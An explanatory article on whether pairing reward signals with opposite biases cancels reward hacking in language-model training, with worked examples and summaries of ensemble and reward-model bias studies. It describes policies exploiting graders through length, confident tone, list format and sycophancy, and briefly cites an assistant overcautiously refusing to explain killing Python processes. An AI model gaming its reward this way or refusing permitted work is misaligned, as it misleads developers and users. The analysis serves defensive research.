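# Do opposing biases cancel when reward signals are combined?

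## Reward signals, their biases, and what it means for two biases to oppose

A reward signal is a number that scores a language model's response to a prompt. In the later stages of training, the model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm makes the highly rated kinds of response more likely. Ideally, the number would be the true reward, meaning whatever the designers want a response to be scored on. They can rarely observe that directly, so they train on a proxy reward, a score that tracks it imperfectly. Many proxies have known biases. For example, some give higher scores to longer answers regardless of content, and others to answers with a confident tone.

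A common remedy for a biased reward signal is to pair it with a second signal biased in the opposite direction. Whether the biases cancel depends on what kind of biases they are, and people use "balancing" rewards to describe several distinct arrangements.

### How training on a reward works

Before training with rewards begins, the model has already learned to predict text and follow instructions. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The reference policy is the policy before reward training.

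Some rewards come from a simple program that checks a final answer or counts words. Others come from a reward model, a network that learns to score from comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the standard recipe. People, or another AI system, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, under the assumption that

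probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 percent chance. If the judges pick long answers more often than the content warrants, the network learns to give longer answers higher scores, because those scores fit the judges' choices better.

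The simplest way to use a proxy is best-of-K, which means sampling K responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged, and experimenters can easily strengthen the selection by increasing K.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, changes the model. For each prompt the current policy writes a group of responses, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and each response gets a score relative to the others:

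advantage of a response = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The algorithm raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones, in limited steps. A bonus that every response in the group receives has no effect, because it raises the mean by the same amount. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where the rewards barely differ. If a developer adds a small length term to a correctness reward and all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of length. The division then puts a difference of a few words on the same scale as the difference between right and wrong.

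Optimizing too hard against a proxy is a long-standing worry. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against small reward models and found that the score from a larger "gold" reward model, their stand-in for human judgement, first rose and then fell. Work by Singhal and colleagues in 2023 made length the standard example of this problem, since learned rewards correlate with length and policies trained on them become verbose.

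Developers therefore keep the policy near its starting point. They measure the distance with the KL divergence: over the responses that the trained policy writes, the average logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference policy. Training then maximises

expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets how tight the leash is. The optimum has a simple form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as their starting point: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). This formula shows what a bias does to behaviour. Take two responses of equal quality, one of which gets an extra point for its length. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the longer one by e², or about 7. With β at 0.25 the factor is about 55.

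Best-of-K also moves away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of log K − (K−1)/K, which is 1.8 for K = 16 and 5.9 for K = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning covers far more KL distance than best-of-K for a similar gain, so KL distance is not a good basis for comparing methods. Their KL penalty had only the effect of stopping training early, since the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

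How far a policy can safely be optimized against a proxy reward depends on the data used to train the proxy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. The law closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. But the same 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and defined the true reward, so the proxies' errors came from too little information, not from biased judges. If the judges all favoured long answers, more comparisons would make the proxy learn that bias more precisely.

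### Reward hacking

Researchers use "reward hacking" loosely for any case where a policy earns a high proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise definition, in which a proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

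In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1 point. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but harmless, because switching plans never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

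Language models can act at random, and Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies that can do so, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two order every policy identically or one of them is constant. A proxy can rank every individual response correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy gives them 0, 2 and 3. Always giving the middle response scores 2 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Tossing a coin between the worst and best responses scores 1.5 on both. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

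The sum of two proxies is itself a proxy, so it will almost always be hackable in the strict sense, however well its parts offset each other. It is more useful to ask how much true reward a policy loses at the amount of optimization developers actually apply. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) comes closer to this by defining reward hacking as optimization that leaves a policy with less true reward than it started with. That definition misses milder damage, such as a model that improves only half as much as it could have.

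### Bias as a slope

A bias, in the sense that matters here, is the change in a reward's score when some feature of the response changes and true quality stays the same. As a first approximation one can write

proxy score = true quality + slope × feature + remaining error,

and the slope is the bias.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for length bias, using correct solutions to school mathematics problems, which averaged 171 words, and longer rewrites that were still correct, which averaged 477 words. A reward that scored the long version 0.6 points higher would have a length bias of about +0.2 points per hundred words. If it scored the long version 0.6 points lower, the slope would be about −0.2, a brevity bias. Both signs occurred among the five models. A reward has a hedging bias if it scores "I'm not entirely sure, but I think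 the answer is 12" above "The answer is 12" even when 12 is plainly right. It has a confidence bias if adding "confidence: high" raises the score of right and wrong answers alike.

Hedging and confidence are less simple than length because the ideal slope on them is not zero. Fein and colleagues propose that a good reward should rank plain correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers. Confidence should therefore raise the reward when the answer is right and lower it when the answer is wrong. Two rewards with constant, opposite slopes on confidence would sum to one that is indifferent to it, which is better than a bias but still fails to favor confidence in right answers or penalize it in wrong ones.

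A slope also depends on the set of responses used to measure it. Lamparth and colleagues use a similar measure called linear reliance, which is the coefficient on a feature in the best straight-line fit to the proxy's scores. Their fit does not hold quality fixed, so a feature that accompanies good answers also gets a coefficient. They point out that the same reward can have different coefficients on the responses a developer tests it with and on those the trained policy writes. Two slopes that offset each other before training may therefore not do so afterwards.

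### Four situations that look alike

Two biases oppose, in the strict sense, when they have slopes of opposite sign on the same feature. If one reward gains *a* points per hundred words and another loses *c*, their weighted sum is neutral on length when the first weight times *a* equals the second weight times *c*. A length penalty is the simplest example, because the developer sets the second slope by hand and subtracts the penalty from a learned reward. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which Lambert describes as extremely sycophantic (prone to telling users what they want to hear), also involved a single feature, agreement with the user, but there the combined reward favored agreement.

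Averaging reduces independent errors even when they do not oppose each other. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward plus random noise unrelated to it. Gao and colleagues show that, if both are normally distributed, the share of the proxy's gain that is real equals the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, half the gain is real. Averaging four proxies with separate noise of that size cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the real share to 80 percent. This is the argument for using an ensemble, in which several reward models score the same response and the developer averages the results. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the members share, since four scores that each rise by 0.2 per hundred words have an average that also rises by 0.2. Noise of this kind also cannot explain the worst failures, in which Gao and colleagues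 saw the true reward fall, because it only makes gains smaller than they look.

Two rewards have complementary blind spots when neither changes with what the other measures. For example, a check of the final answer gives the same score whether the response is ten words or a thousand, and a brevity reward gives the same score to a true answer and an equally short false one. Combining them helps by covering more of what matters, since there is no bias to cancel. In the cleaning robot example, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic and another that gives 1 each for the bedroom and the kitchen add up to exactly the true reward. Tripling the first proxy's weight, however, makes the attic alone again outrank the other two rooms together. Correctness and calibrated confidence are also complementary, where calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. An answer check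 doesn't measure how confident the model sounded, while a calibration score alone gives full marks to a wrong answer offered with zero confidence.

Conflicting goals differ from opposing biases because both features belong to the true reward. A model should help its user and avoid helping anyone do serious harm, and when a request brings these goals into conflict, no weighting satisfies both. Combining the rewards then produces a compromise rather than a cancellation, and people can reasonably disagree about where that compromise should lie. Rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard example, although ordinary bias affects them too. Lambert recalls that in 2023 Claude 2.1 declined to tell a user how to kill the Python processes on a server. Nobody's safety was at stake, so correcting the overreaction to the word "kill" would have required no compromise between the two goals.

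### What can happen to the exploitation

Combining two rewards can have three outcomes. If the exploitation cancels, the policy trained on the combined reward stops drifting on the biased feature, true reward rises, and no other irrelevant feature starts to drift. If it only weakens, the drift is smaller or takes more optimization to appear; with a length bias, for example, answers still grow longer than they should, but by less. If the second signal has too much weight, the policy starts to exploit brevity instead, because the combined reward now falls with length.

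Exploitation can also move to another feature. The original bias appears to be fixed, but the policy settles on a joint loophole, a kind of response that scores well on the combined reward despite its low true quality. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias shifts the optimization pressure to another feature. This could happen because removing length from the score leaves every other error in place, and because surface features are correlated in real text, so changing one tends to shift others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, gave an earlier hint of this. A length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse.

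The three outcomes can be hard to tell apart. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed collection of responses can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. The difference is in what the policy writes after training.

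## A worked example with two graders whose length biases are opposite

Suppose two graders score the same answers. One favors long answers and the other favors short ones just as strongly. Each answer has a quality q, a length L and a confidence of tone c, all in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. An answer with L = 1 is therefore longer than about 84 percent of what the model wrote before training. The true reward is q alone, and the graders score

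grader A = q + L + 0.3c

grader B = q − L + 0.3c.

Their average is q + 0.3c. The length biases cancel, but both graders mildly prefer a confident tone, and averaging does not reduce that shared error.

Subtracting q from each score leaves the graders' errors, L + 0.3c and −L + 0.3c. Each error has a variance of 1.09 and their covariance is −0.91, so their correlation is about −0.83. By that measure, the errors are nearly perfect opposites.

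To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that under the reference policy q, L and c are independent and normally distributed, and that the scores are linear functions of them. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for its reward and KL penalty.

### What training does to quality, length and confidence

If the reward has slope w on a feature x, the e^(reward/β) formula for the optimum multiplies the bell curve e^(−x²/2) by e^(wx/β). The result is another bell curve of the same width, centered at w/β instead of 0. Lamparth and colleagues use this fact in a similar three-feature example. Each feature shifts in proportion to its slope, and the KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts.

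We now fix the KL divergence at 2 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This is about how far best-of-19 moves from the reference policy. Since 2²/2 = 2, the policy can move by 2 standard deviations in total, and the expected reward is highest when the whole move is in the direction in which the reward rises fastest. No other policy at that KL divergence has a higher expected reward, because policies of this exponential form give the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, as Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) explain in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*.

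Grader A has slopes of 1, 1 and 0.3. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.45, so quality moves by 2 × 1/1.45 = 1.38. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Reward used in training | Shift in quality | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A alone | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.42 |
| Grader B alone | 1.38 | −1.38 | 0.42 |
| Average of A and B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.57 |
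| True quality | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

After training with grader A alone, the typical answer is at about the 92nd percentile of the original answers in both quality and length. After training with the average of the two graders' scores, it is at the 97th percentile in quality and is of ordinary length. Averaging gives 96 percent of the improvement that a perfect grader would. However, the typical answer's confidence is at the 72nd percentile with the average, up from the 66th with grader A, even though each grader scores confidence the same way as before.

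The extra confidence comes from holding the KL divergence fixed. With grader A, much of the 2 nats came from changes in length. The average doesn't reward length, so the policy reaches 2 nats by changing more in the traits that are still rewarded. If the developer instead holds β fixed at the value that gave 2 nats with grader A, cancellation removes the length bias without changing the other shifts. Quality still moves by 1.38 and confidence by 0.42, while length doesn't change and the KL divergence is only 1.04 nats.

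The training method determines which comparison applies. Lamparth and colleagues point out that dividing rewards by their standard deviation, a common step in training, multiplies the effective β by that standard deviation. In this example the standard deviation is 1.45 for grader A and 1.04 for the average, so the division makes the total shift the same for both. A developer who normalizes rewards, or who trains until the policy reaches a set distance, will see the extra push on confidence.

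Averaging the two rewards can still be worthwhile, even though it increases overconfidence. At fixed KL, cancellation multiplies the shifts in quality and confidence by the same factor, 1.38. Suppose each standard deviation of overconfidence does as much harm as losing d units of quality. The net gain is then proportional to 1 − 0.3d under both a single grader's reward and the average, so the average does better unless d exceeds 3.3, above which training on either reward does harm. The danger is greater if the harm accelerates as confidence rises, or if the shared slope is large. With a shared slope of 1 instead of 0.3, the average moves quality and confidence by 1.41 each, and a confident tone is rewarded as much as being right.

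### Unequal slopes and unequal scales

If grader A's length slope is 1.0 and grader B's is −0.6, their average has a slope of 0.2. Optimizing against the average to 2 nats raises quality by 1.88 and length by 0.38. This length bias is much weaker than grader A's, but more optimization will make it more visible.

Giving grader A a weight of 0.375 and grader B a weight of 0.625 brings the length slope back to zero. No weights can do the same for confidence, because both graders reward confidence at the same rate relative to quality, so any weights that removed confidence from the combined score would also remove quality.

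The result also depends on the graders' scales. If grader B's scores are spread twice as widely as grader A's, the plain average is 1.5q − 0.5L + 0.45c, and the policy learns to be brief. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) therefore puts all scores on a common scale before averaging, using data held out from both training and testing.

### Curves that cross instead of cancelling

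Real graders' scores rarely change linearly with length. Suppose one grader adds 1 point per 100 tokens (word fragments) up to 400 tokens and nothing after that, while another subtracts 1 point per 200 tokens at every length.

| Length in tokens | Bonus | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 400 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 600 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| 800 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The sum peaks at 400 tokens for every question, whether the answer should be a date or a legal analysis. A straight line fitted to these five points has a slope of exactly zero, so a developer who checks the correlation between length and reward will conclude that the biases cancel. The policy would still learn to favor 400-token answers. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a 400-token answer over an equally good 100-token answer by e³, or about 20.

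Curvature can also change the spread of a feature without moving its average. Suppose the two graders' slopes cancel, but both give a bonus of 0.1 × L² to unusually long or short answers. At β = 0.5, the average length stays the same but the variance grows by two thirds, so very long and very short answers both become more common. If the bonus is large enough relative to β, the objective has no optimum, because ever more extreme lengths keep increasing it.

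A curved reward also has no single slope to offset. Lamparth and colleagues work out a case where the reward contains both a linear term and a squared term in the biased feature. The same reward has a measured slope of +1.0 on responses whose average feature value is 0, and −1.4 on responses averaging −1.5. A developer who builds a second signal to offset the measured slope could therefore give that signal a positive or negative slope, depending on which responses they measured.

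### Cancelling across questions but not within them

Suppose the combined reward favors longer answers to programming questions, with a slope of +0.5, and shorter answers to factual questions, with a slope of −0.5. Over an even mix of the two, the average slope is zero. But the policy sees each question before it answers, so it can still exploit both biases by padding its programming answers and shortening its factual ones, without changing its average length.

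Pooling scores across questions can hide a length bias even when every question has the same one. For example, an easy question might have answers of 100 and 200 words that score 3 and 4, and a hard question might have answers of 300 and 400 words that score 2.5 and 3.5. The best-fit line through these four points is flat, but on each question the longer answer scores one point higher, and only comparisons between answers to the same question affect what the policy learns.

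Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern in real reward models. They tested five models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, using a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. The average strength of the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the models switched from favoring long answers to favoring short ones. The correction worked as designed on the pooled data, but a policy does not optimize against pooled data.

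### Features that travel together

The result depends on the assumption that length and confidence are independent. Suppose instead that they have a correlation of −0.3 in the model's original answers, perhaps because longer answers contain more hedging. Training that increases one then tends to reduce the other. Under grader A, rewarding length lowers confidence by exactly as much as rewarding confidence directly raises it, so confidence does not change at 2 nats. A developer who examined the trained policy would find a verbose model with an ordinary tone.

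Adding grader B removes the push towards length, which had limited the increase in confidence. The policy now moves by 0.57 towards confidence and by 0.17 towards brevity. This is a small example of bias substitution. Grader A was biased towards confidence from the start, but its length bias masked the effect.

Length may also be correlated with quality. If the correlation is 0.3, optimizing against grader A raises quality by 1.59 at a KL divergence of 2 nats, partly because longer answers are better on average. Replacing grader A with the average of the two graders removes the length bias. This increases the quality gain to 1.92 if the developer holds the KL divergence fixed, but reduces it to 1.22 if β is held fixed instead.

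### The variance of the averaged error

For larger ensembles a general formula replaces case-by-case calculation. Let J graders have errors with variance σ² each, and let ρ be the average correlation between pairs of them. The variance of the averaged error is 1/J² times the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, which comes to

v = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

For graders A and B, σ² is 1.09, J is 2 and ρ is −0.83, so v is 0.09, the variance of the leftover 0.3c.

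Afrin and Shihab express the same result as an effective number of graders, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), for J graders whose errors have correlation ρ. Graders A and B are equivalent to about 12 graders with independent errors of the same size. Positive correlation greatly reduces the effective number. Ten graders with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more graders never raises that number above 2. Wang and colleagues derive the same limit for models that choose between two answers. If each model is right 84 percent of the time, their formula gives a combined accuracy of 98 percent for four models with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined accuracy is at most 92 percent for any number of models.

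A variance cannot be negative, so the formula also sets a limit on opposition:

ρ ≥ −1/(J − 1).

Two graders can have a correlation of −1, but the average correlation between pairs cannot fall below −0.5 for three graders, −0.33 for four, or −0.11 for ten. This is because if grader B is the opposite of grader A, a third grader who is the opposite of B must agree with A. Strong opposition between every pair is therefore possible only in small ensembles.

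The biases in a large ensemble can still cancel completely. If two graders favor length and two favor brevity, all equally strongly, the average correlation ρ between their biases is −1/3, and their average score has no length bias. But a developer has to arrange that balance deliberately. Graders trained on similar data tend to share errors, so adding more of them usually raises ρ.

### What a search over K answers can exploit

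Variance describes a typical response, whereas best-of-K picks an unusual one. It favors responses that the graders overrate, and a larger K gives it more chances to find them. Afrin and Shihab prove that the selected response's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by no more than

√(2v log K),

plus any error that is the same for every answer to the question and so cannot affect the choice.

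The proof starts with the largest of the K averaged errors, which the overstatement cannot exceed. For any positive number λ, the expected value of that largest error is at most 1/λ times the logarithm of the sum of the expected values of e^(λ × error). If the errors are normal with variance v, this equals (log K)/λ + λv/2. Choosing λ to minimize this expression gives the bound.

With two graders, σ = 1 and K = 100, the bound changes with the correlation as follows. The last column shows the expected largest error itself, for independent normal errors.

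| Correlation ρ | Variance v | Bound | Expected largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.63 | 2.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Opposite length biases help a great deal here, and a wider search erodes the benefit slowly. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies the bound by only 1.41. For the original two graders, best-of-100 selects an answer 1.73 standard deviations above average in quality when it uses grader A alone, and 2.40 above when it uses the average of A and B.

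The bound holds if the errors are normal, or if extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. The variance alone doesn't show whether this condition is met. A grader that is accurate on nearly everything but gives an enormous score to one odd phrase may have a small error variance and still produce a terrible best-of-K result. Afrin and Shihab checked their bounds in simulations with normal errors and found no violations in 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K. They simulated only correlations between 0 and 0.9, so the figures for opposing graders are supported only by the algebra.

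### Where the idea comes from

The algebra is older than language models. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, analyzed why averaging several estimators often predicts better than using one. Leaving out noise in the data, their result for M estimators, in the form that *DICE* (2021) gives, is

expected squared error = (average bias)² + (1/M) × average variance + (1 − 1/M) × average covariance.

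Bias here means an estimator's average error over the training sets it might have received. Opposing length biases can enter this formula in two places. For a single long answer, grader A consistently scores too high and grader B consistently scores too low, so their errors cancel in the bias term. Over many answers of varying length, their opposing errors appear as negative covariance.

Liu and Yao turned the covariance term into a training method. In *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999) they trained the members of an ensemble together, and reported that the resulting ensembles generalized well. *Stochastic Configuration Networks Ensemble for Large-Scale Data Analytics* (2017) writes out the quantity that each member minimizes, which apart from a constant factor is

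(member's prediction − target)² − λ × (member's prediction − ensemble average)².

The first term penalizes a member for being wrong. The second rewards it for differing from the others, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of that reward. Suppose the target is 10 and two members predict 13 and 9. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, and each prediction is 2 away from their average of 11, so the squared difference is 4. With λ at 1, the losses are 9 − 4 = 5 and 1 − 4 = −3, which average to 1, the squared error of the ensemble. Only the average prediction matters at that setting, so predictions of 110 and −90 would give a loss of zero, although neither is useful alone.

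Developers still build ensembles from models whose errors overlap little. In *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tekin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to select a small group of such language models and a second to combine their answers. The system beat the best single model by up to 8.48 percent across five benchmarks.

### Why an optimizer can undo the cancellation

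In all of this work, the ensemble predicts answers to questions that somebody else chose and that do not change in response to its mistakes. During training, however, a policy moves towards whatever responses the combined reward overrates. A negative correlation measured before training therefore describes only the graders' errors on the old responses.

This can go wrong if grader B's length penalty grows as before up to L = 2 and then stays constant, perhaps because grader B saw few very long answers in training. Only 2.3 percent of the reference policy's answers lie beyond L = 2, and the correlation between the graders' errors is still −0.83 to two decimals. But beyond that point grader B no longer offsets the increase in grader A's bias, and the average score rises by half a point for each further standard deviation of length.

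| β | Share of answers beyond L = 2 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 2.3% |
| 0.52 (about 2 nats) | 3.4% |
| 0.25 | 6.5% |
| 0.125 (about 38 nats) | 50% |
| 0.10 | 93% |

A developer would probably notice nothing at 2 nats. The share of very long answers then grows slowly until, within a narrow range of β, it rises from a small minority to nearly all of the model's output. This pair of graders would have passed a test under light optimization.

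Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to adaptive searches, where each new candidate can depend on the scores of earlier ones. The extension holds only if the averaged error on the next candidate still centers on zero and stays within the same limits, whatever the search has found so far. In the modified example, that condition fails as soon as the search starts proposing answers beyond L = 2. They also state that their result does not cover training in which the policy keeps changing and the condition can fail.

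## Averaging several reward models

The example gave graders A and B opposite length biases. Averaging real reward models can cancel a bias only if some of the models are biased in one direction and some in the other.

### The biases of five real reward models

Fein and colleagues measured length bias and four other biases in the same five reward models. Three are recent Skywork models, which share a training procedure, and one is a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth is an older, weaker model from 2023, a modified version of the language model DeBERTa.

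The test for length bias had each reward model score a right and a wrong answer to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. DeBERTa scored the right answer higher 49.5 percent of the time when that answer was concise, which is no better than chance, and 83.7 percent of the time when it was a long rewrite. The four newer models did 7.5 to 25 percentage points worse when the right answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

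Answer order also affected the models differently. When a question listed the possible answers in a sentence, DeBERTa did better if the correct one came last, and the other four did better if it came first.

All five reward models were biased in the same direction on hedging and sycophancy. Opening a right answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. When a user's wrong suggestion was added to questions the reward models had gotten right without it, they preferred the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time.

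Style was measured by how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of others. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 between this measure and the reward. These correlations do not control for quality, so some of the preference may reflect better responses.

| Feature | DeBERTa | Four newer models |
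|---|---|---|
| Length, mathematics | favors long | all favor short |
| Length, general instructions | favors long | three favor long, one short |
| Order of listed answers | favors last | all favor first |
| Hedging | penalizes | all penalize |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | rewards | all reward |
| Style of Qwen2.5-7B | favors | all favor |
| Style of Llama-2-7B | favors | three disfavor, one neutral |

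Opposing biases do exist, but most of the opposition comes from DeBERTa, which is poorly suited to averaging with the others. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of good and bad responses, it picked the good response 26 percent of the time, against 70 to 89 percent for the newer models. Its scores also span a much smaller range. It gave good and bad responses average scores of 0.514 and 0.509, while one Skywork model gave them 18.1 and −2.2, so DeBERTa would have almost no effect on a plain average. Standardizing the scores would give it a meaningful influence on how the average treats length, but would also add a score that carries little information about quality.

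The direction of the length bias also depends on the task. The three Skywork models penalized long answers in mathematics, but on general instructions their scores rose slightly with length. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlations were 0.07 to 0.13 for the Skywork models and 0.17 for DeBERTa. Response quality was again not held constant, so the longer responses may have been better. But a developer who paired DeBERTa with a Skywork model because of the mathematics results could find that both favor length on other tasks. For hedging and sycophancy, none of the five models could offset the others.

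### Judges that make the same mistakes

Another way to look for opposing biases is to compare judges' mistakes without asking what caused them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

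The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of graders, nine such judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges would never raise that above 2.6. The least correlated pair had a correlation of 0.16, so no two judges had opposing errors overall. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas the expected number with independent errors was less than one.

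Using judges from different developers barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 for two judges from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The three most similar pairs all combined judges from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues similarly found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures and providers differed.

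Kohli's main test could miss some opposing biases. With three possible answers, two judges can be wrong in opposite directions and still both count as wrong. The study's second task avoids this problem by having the judges choose the better of two responses. A judge that favors long answers and one that favors short answers would fail on different pairs, which would lower the correlation. The average correlation on this task was 0.44, slightly higher than on the main test.

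The majority vote was right on 92.7 percent of these pairs, and the best single judge on 95.5 percent. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because a developer needs labeled examples to know which judge is best. But Kohli also used labeled examples to weight the judges by accuracy, and the weighted vote did no better than a plain vote on that task.

### Three rules for combining the scores

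An average is only one possible aggregation rule. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious ones:

mean = average of the members' scores

worst case = lowest of the members' scores

uncertainty-weighted = average of the scores − λ × variance of the scores.

Suppose five reward models score one response 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, and all score another response 4.5. The mean rule ranks the first response higher, by 5 to 4.5. The worst-case rule ranks it lower, because its lowest score is 4. The uncertainty-weighted rule also ranks it lower, because its scores have a variance of 4, which reduces its mean from 5 to 3 when λ is 0.5. If the 9 was a mistake, the last two rules keep it from changing the ranking. But if all five models mistakenly score a response 9, all three rules return 9.

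The cautious rules are less suitable when biases oppose each other. For graders A and B, the three rules give

mean = q + 0.3c

worst case = q − |L| + 0.3c

uncertainty-weighted = q − λL² + 0.3c.

The mean does not depend on length, while the other two rules penalize answers of unusual length because the graders' scores differ on them. With λ and β both at 0.5, training on the uncertainty-weighted score would cut the variance of length to a third of its original value, so answers would cluster around the old average length even when a question needed a much shorter or longer answer. All three rules leave the bias towards a confident tone unchanged, because the graders share it.

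Coste and colleagues tested the rules on ensembles of five reward models, in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the comparisons in place of humans, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The members of each ensemble trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

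With best-of-K, for K up to 12,500, all three rules beat the average single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and by up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true reward eventually began to fall under the mean rule but not under the two cautious rules.

The researchers also trained policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, changes the policy in small steps. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without making the policy noticeably worse. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended up clearly worse.

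The members' disagreement during PPO helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only about 20 percent under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The policy trained on the mean apparently drifted towards responses that some members overrated.

These results are encouraging for ensembles, but the setup favored them. As in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the model that defined the true reward also produced the labels, and the label flips were random, so averaging could remove much of the proxies' error.

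### Exploits that survived averaging

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data instead and reached a more mixed result. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared a single run.

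Within each task and model size, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. Models from the same pretraining run shared more of their errors, which made them less useful to each other. With the largest reward models and the mean rule, best-of-K summaries beat the reference policy's summaries this often, according to a larger reward model:

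| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with separate pretraining | 90% |

The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members, and the mean usually performed best or close to it. Cautious rules, such as the minimum, also need the members' scores to share a zero point. A score learned from comparisons has no natural zero, since adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves all the predicted choices the same. The minimum could therefore depend mostly on which member had the lowest offset. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this with an extra training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

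They then examined what the policies wrote after reinforcement learning, and found several exploits that the ensemble of separately pretrained models had not stopped:

- **Lists.** About 8 percent of the assistant responses in the preference data were in list format, with no difference between preferred and rejected ones. After training, the share was about 50 percent for three of the five members and also for the ensemble.
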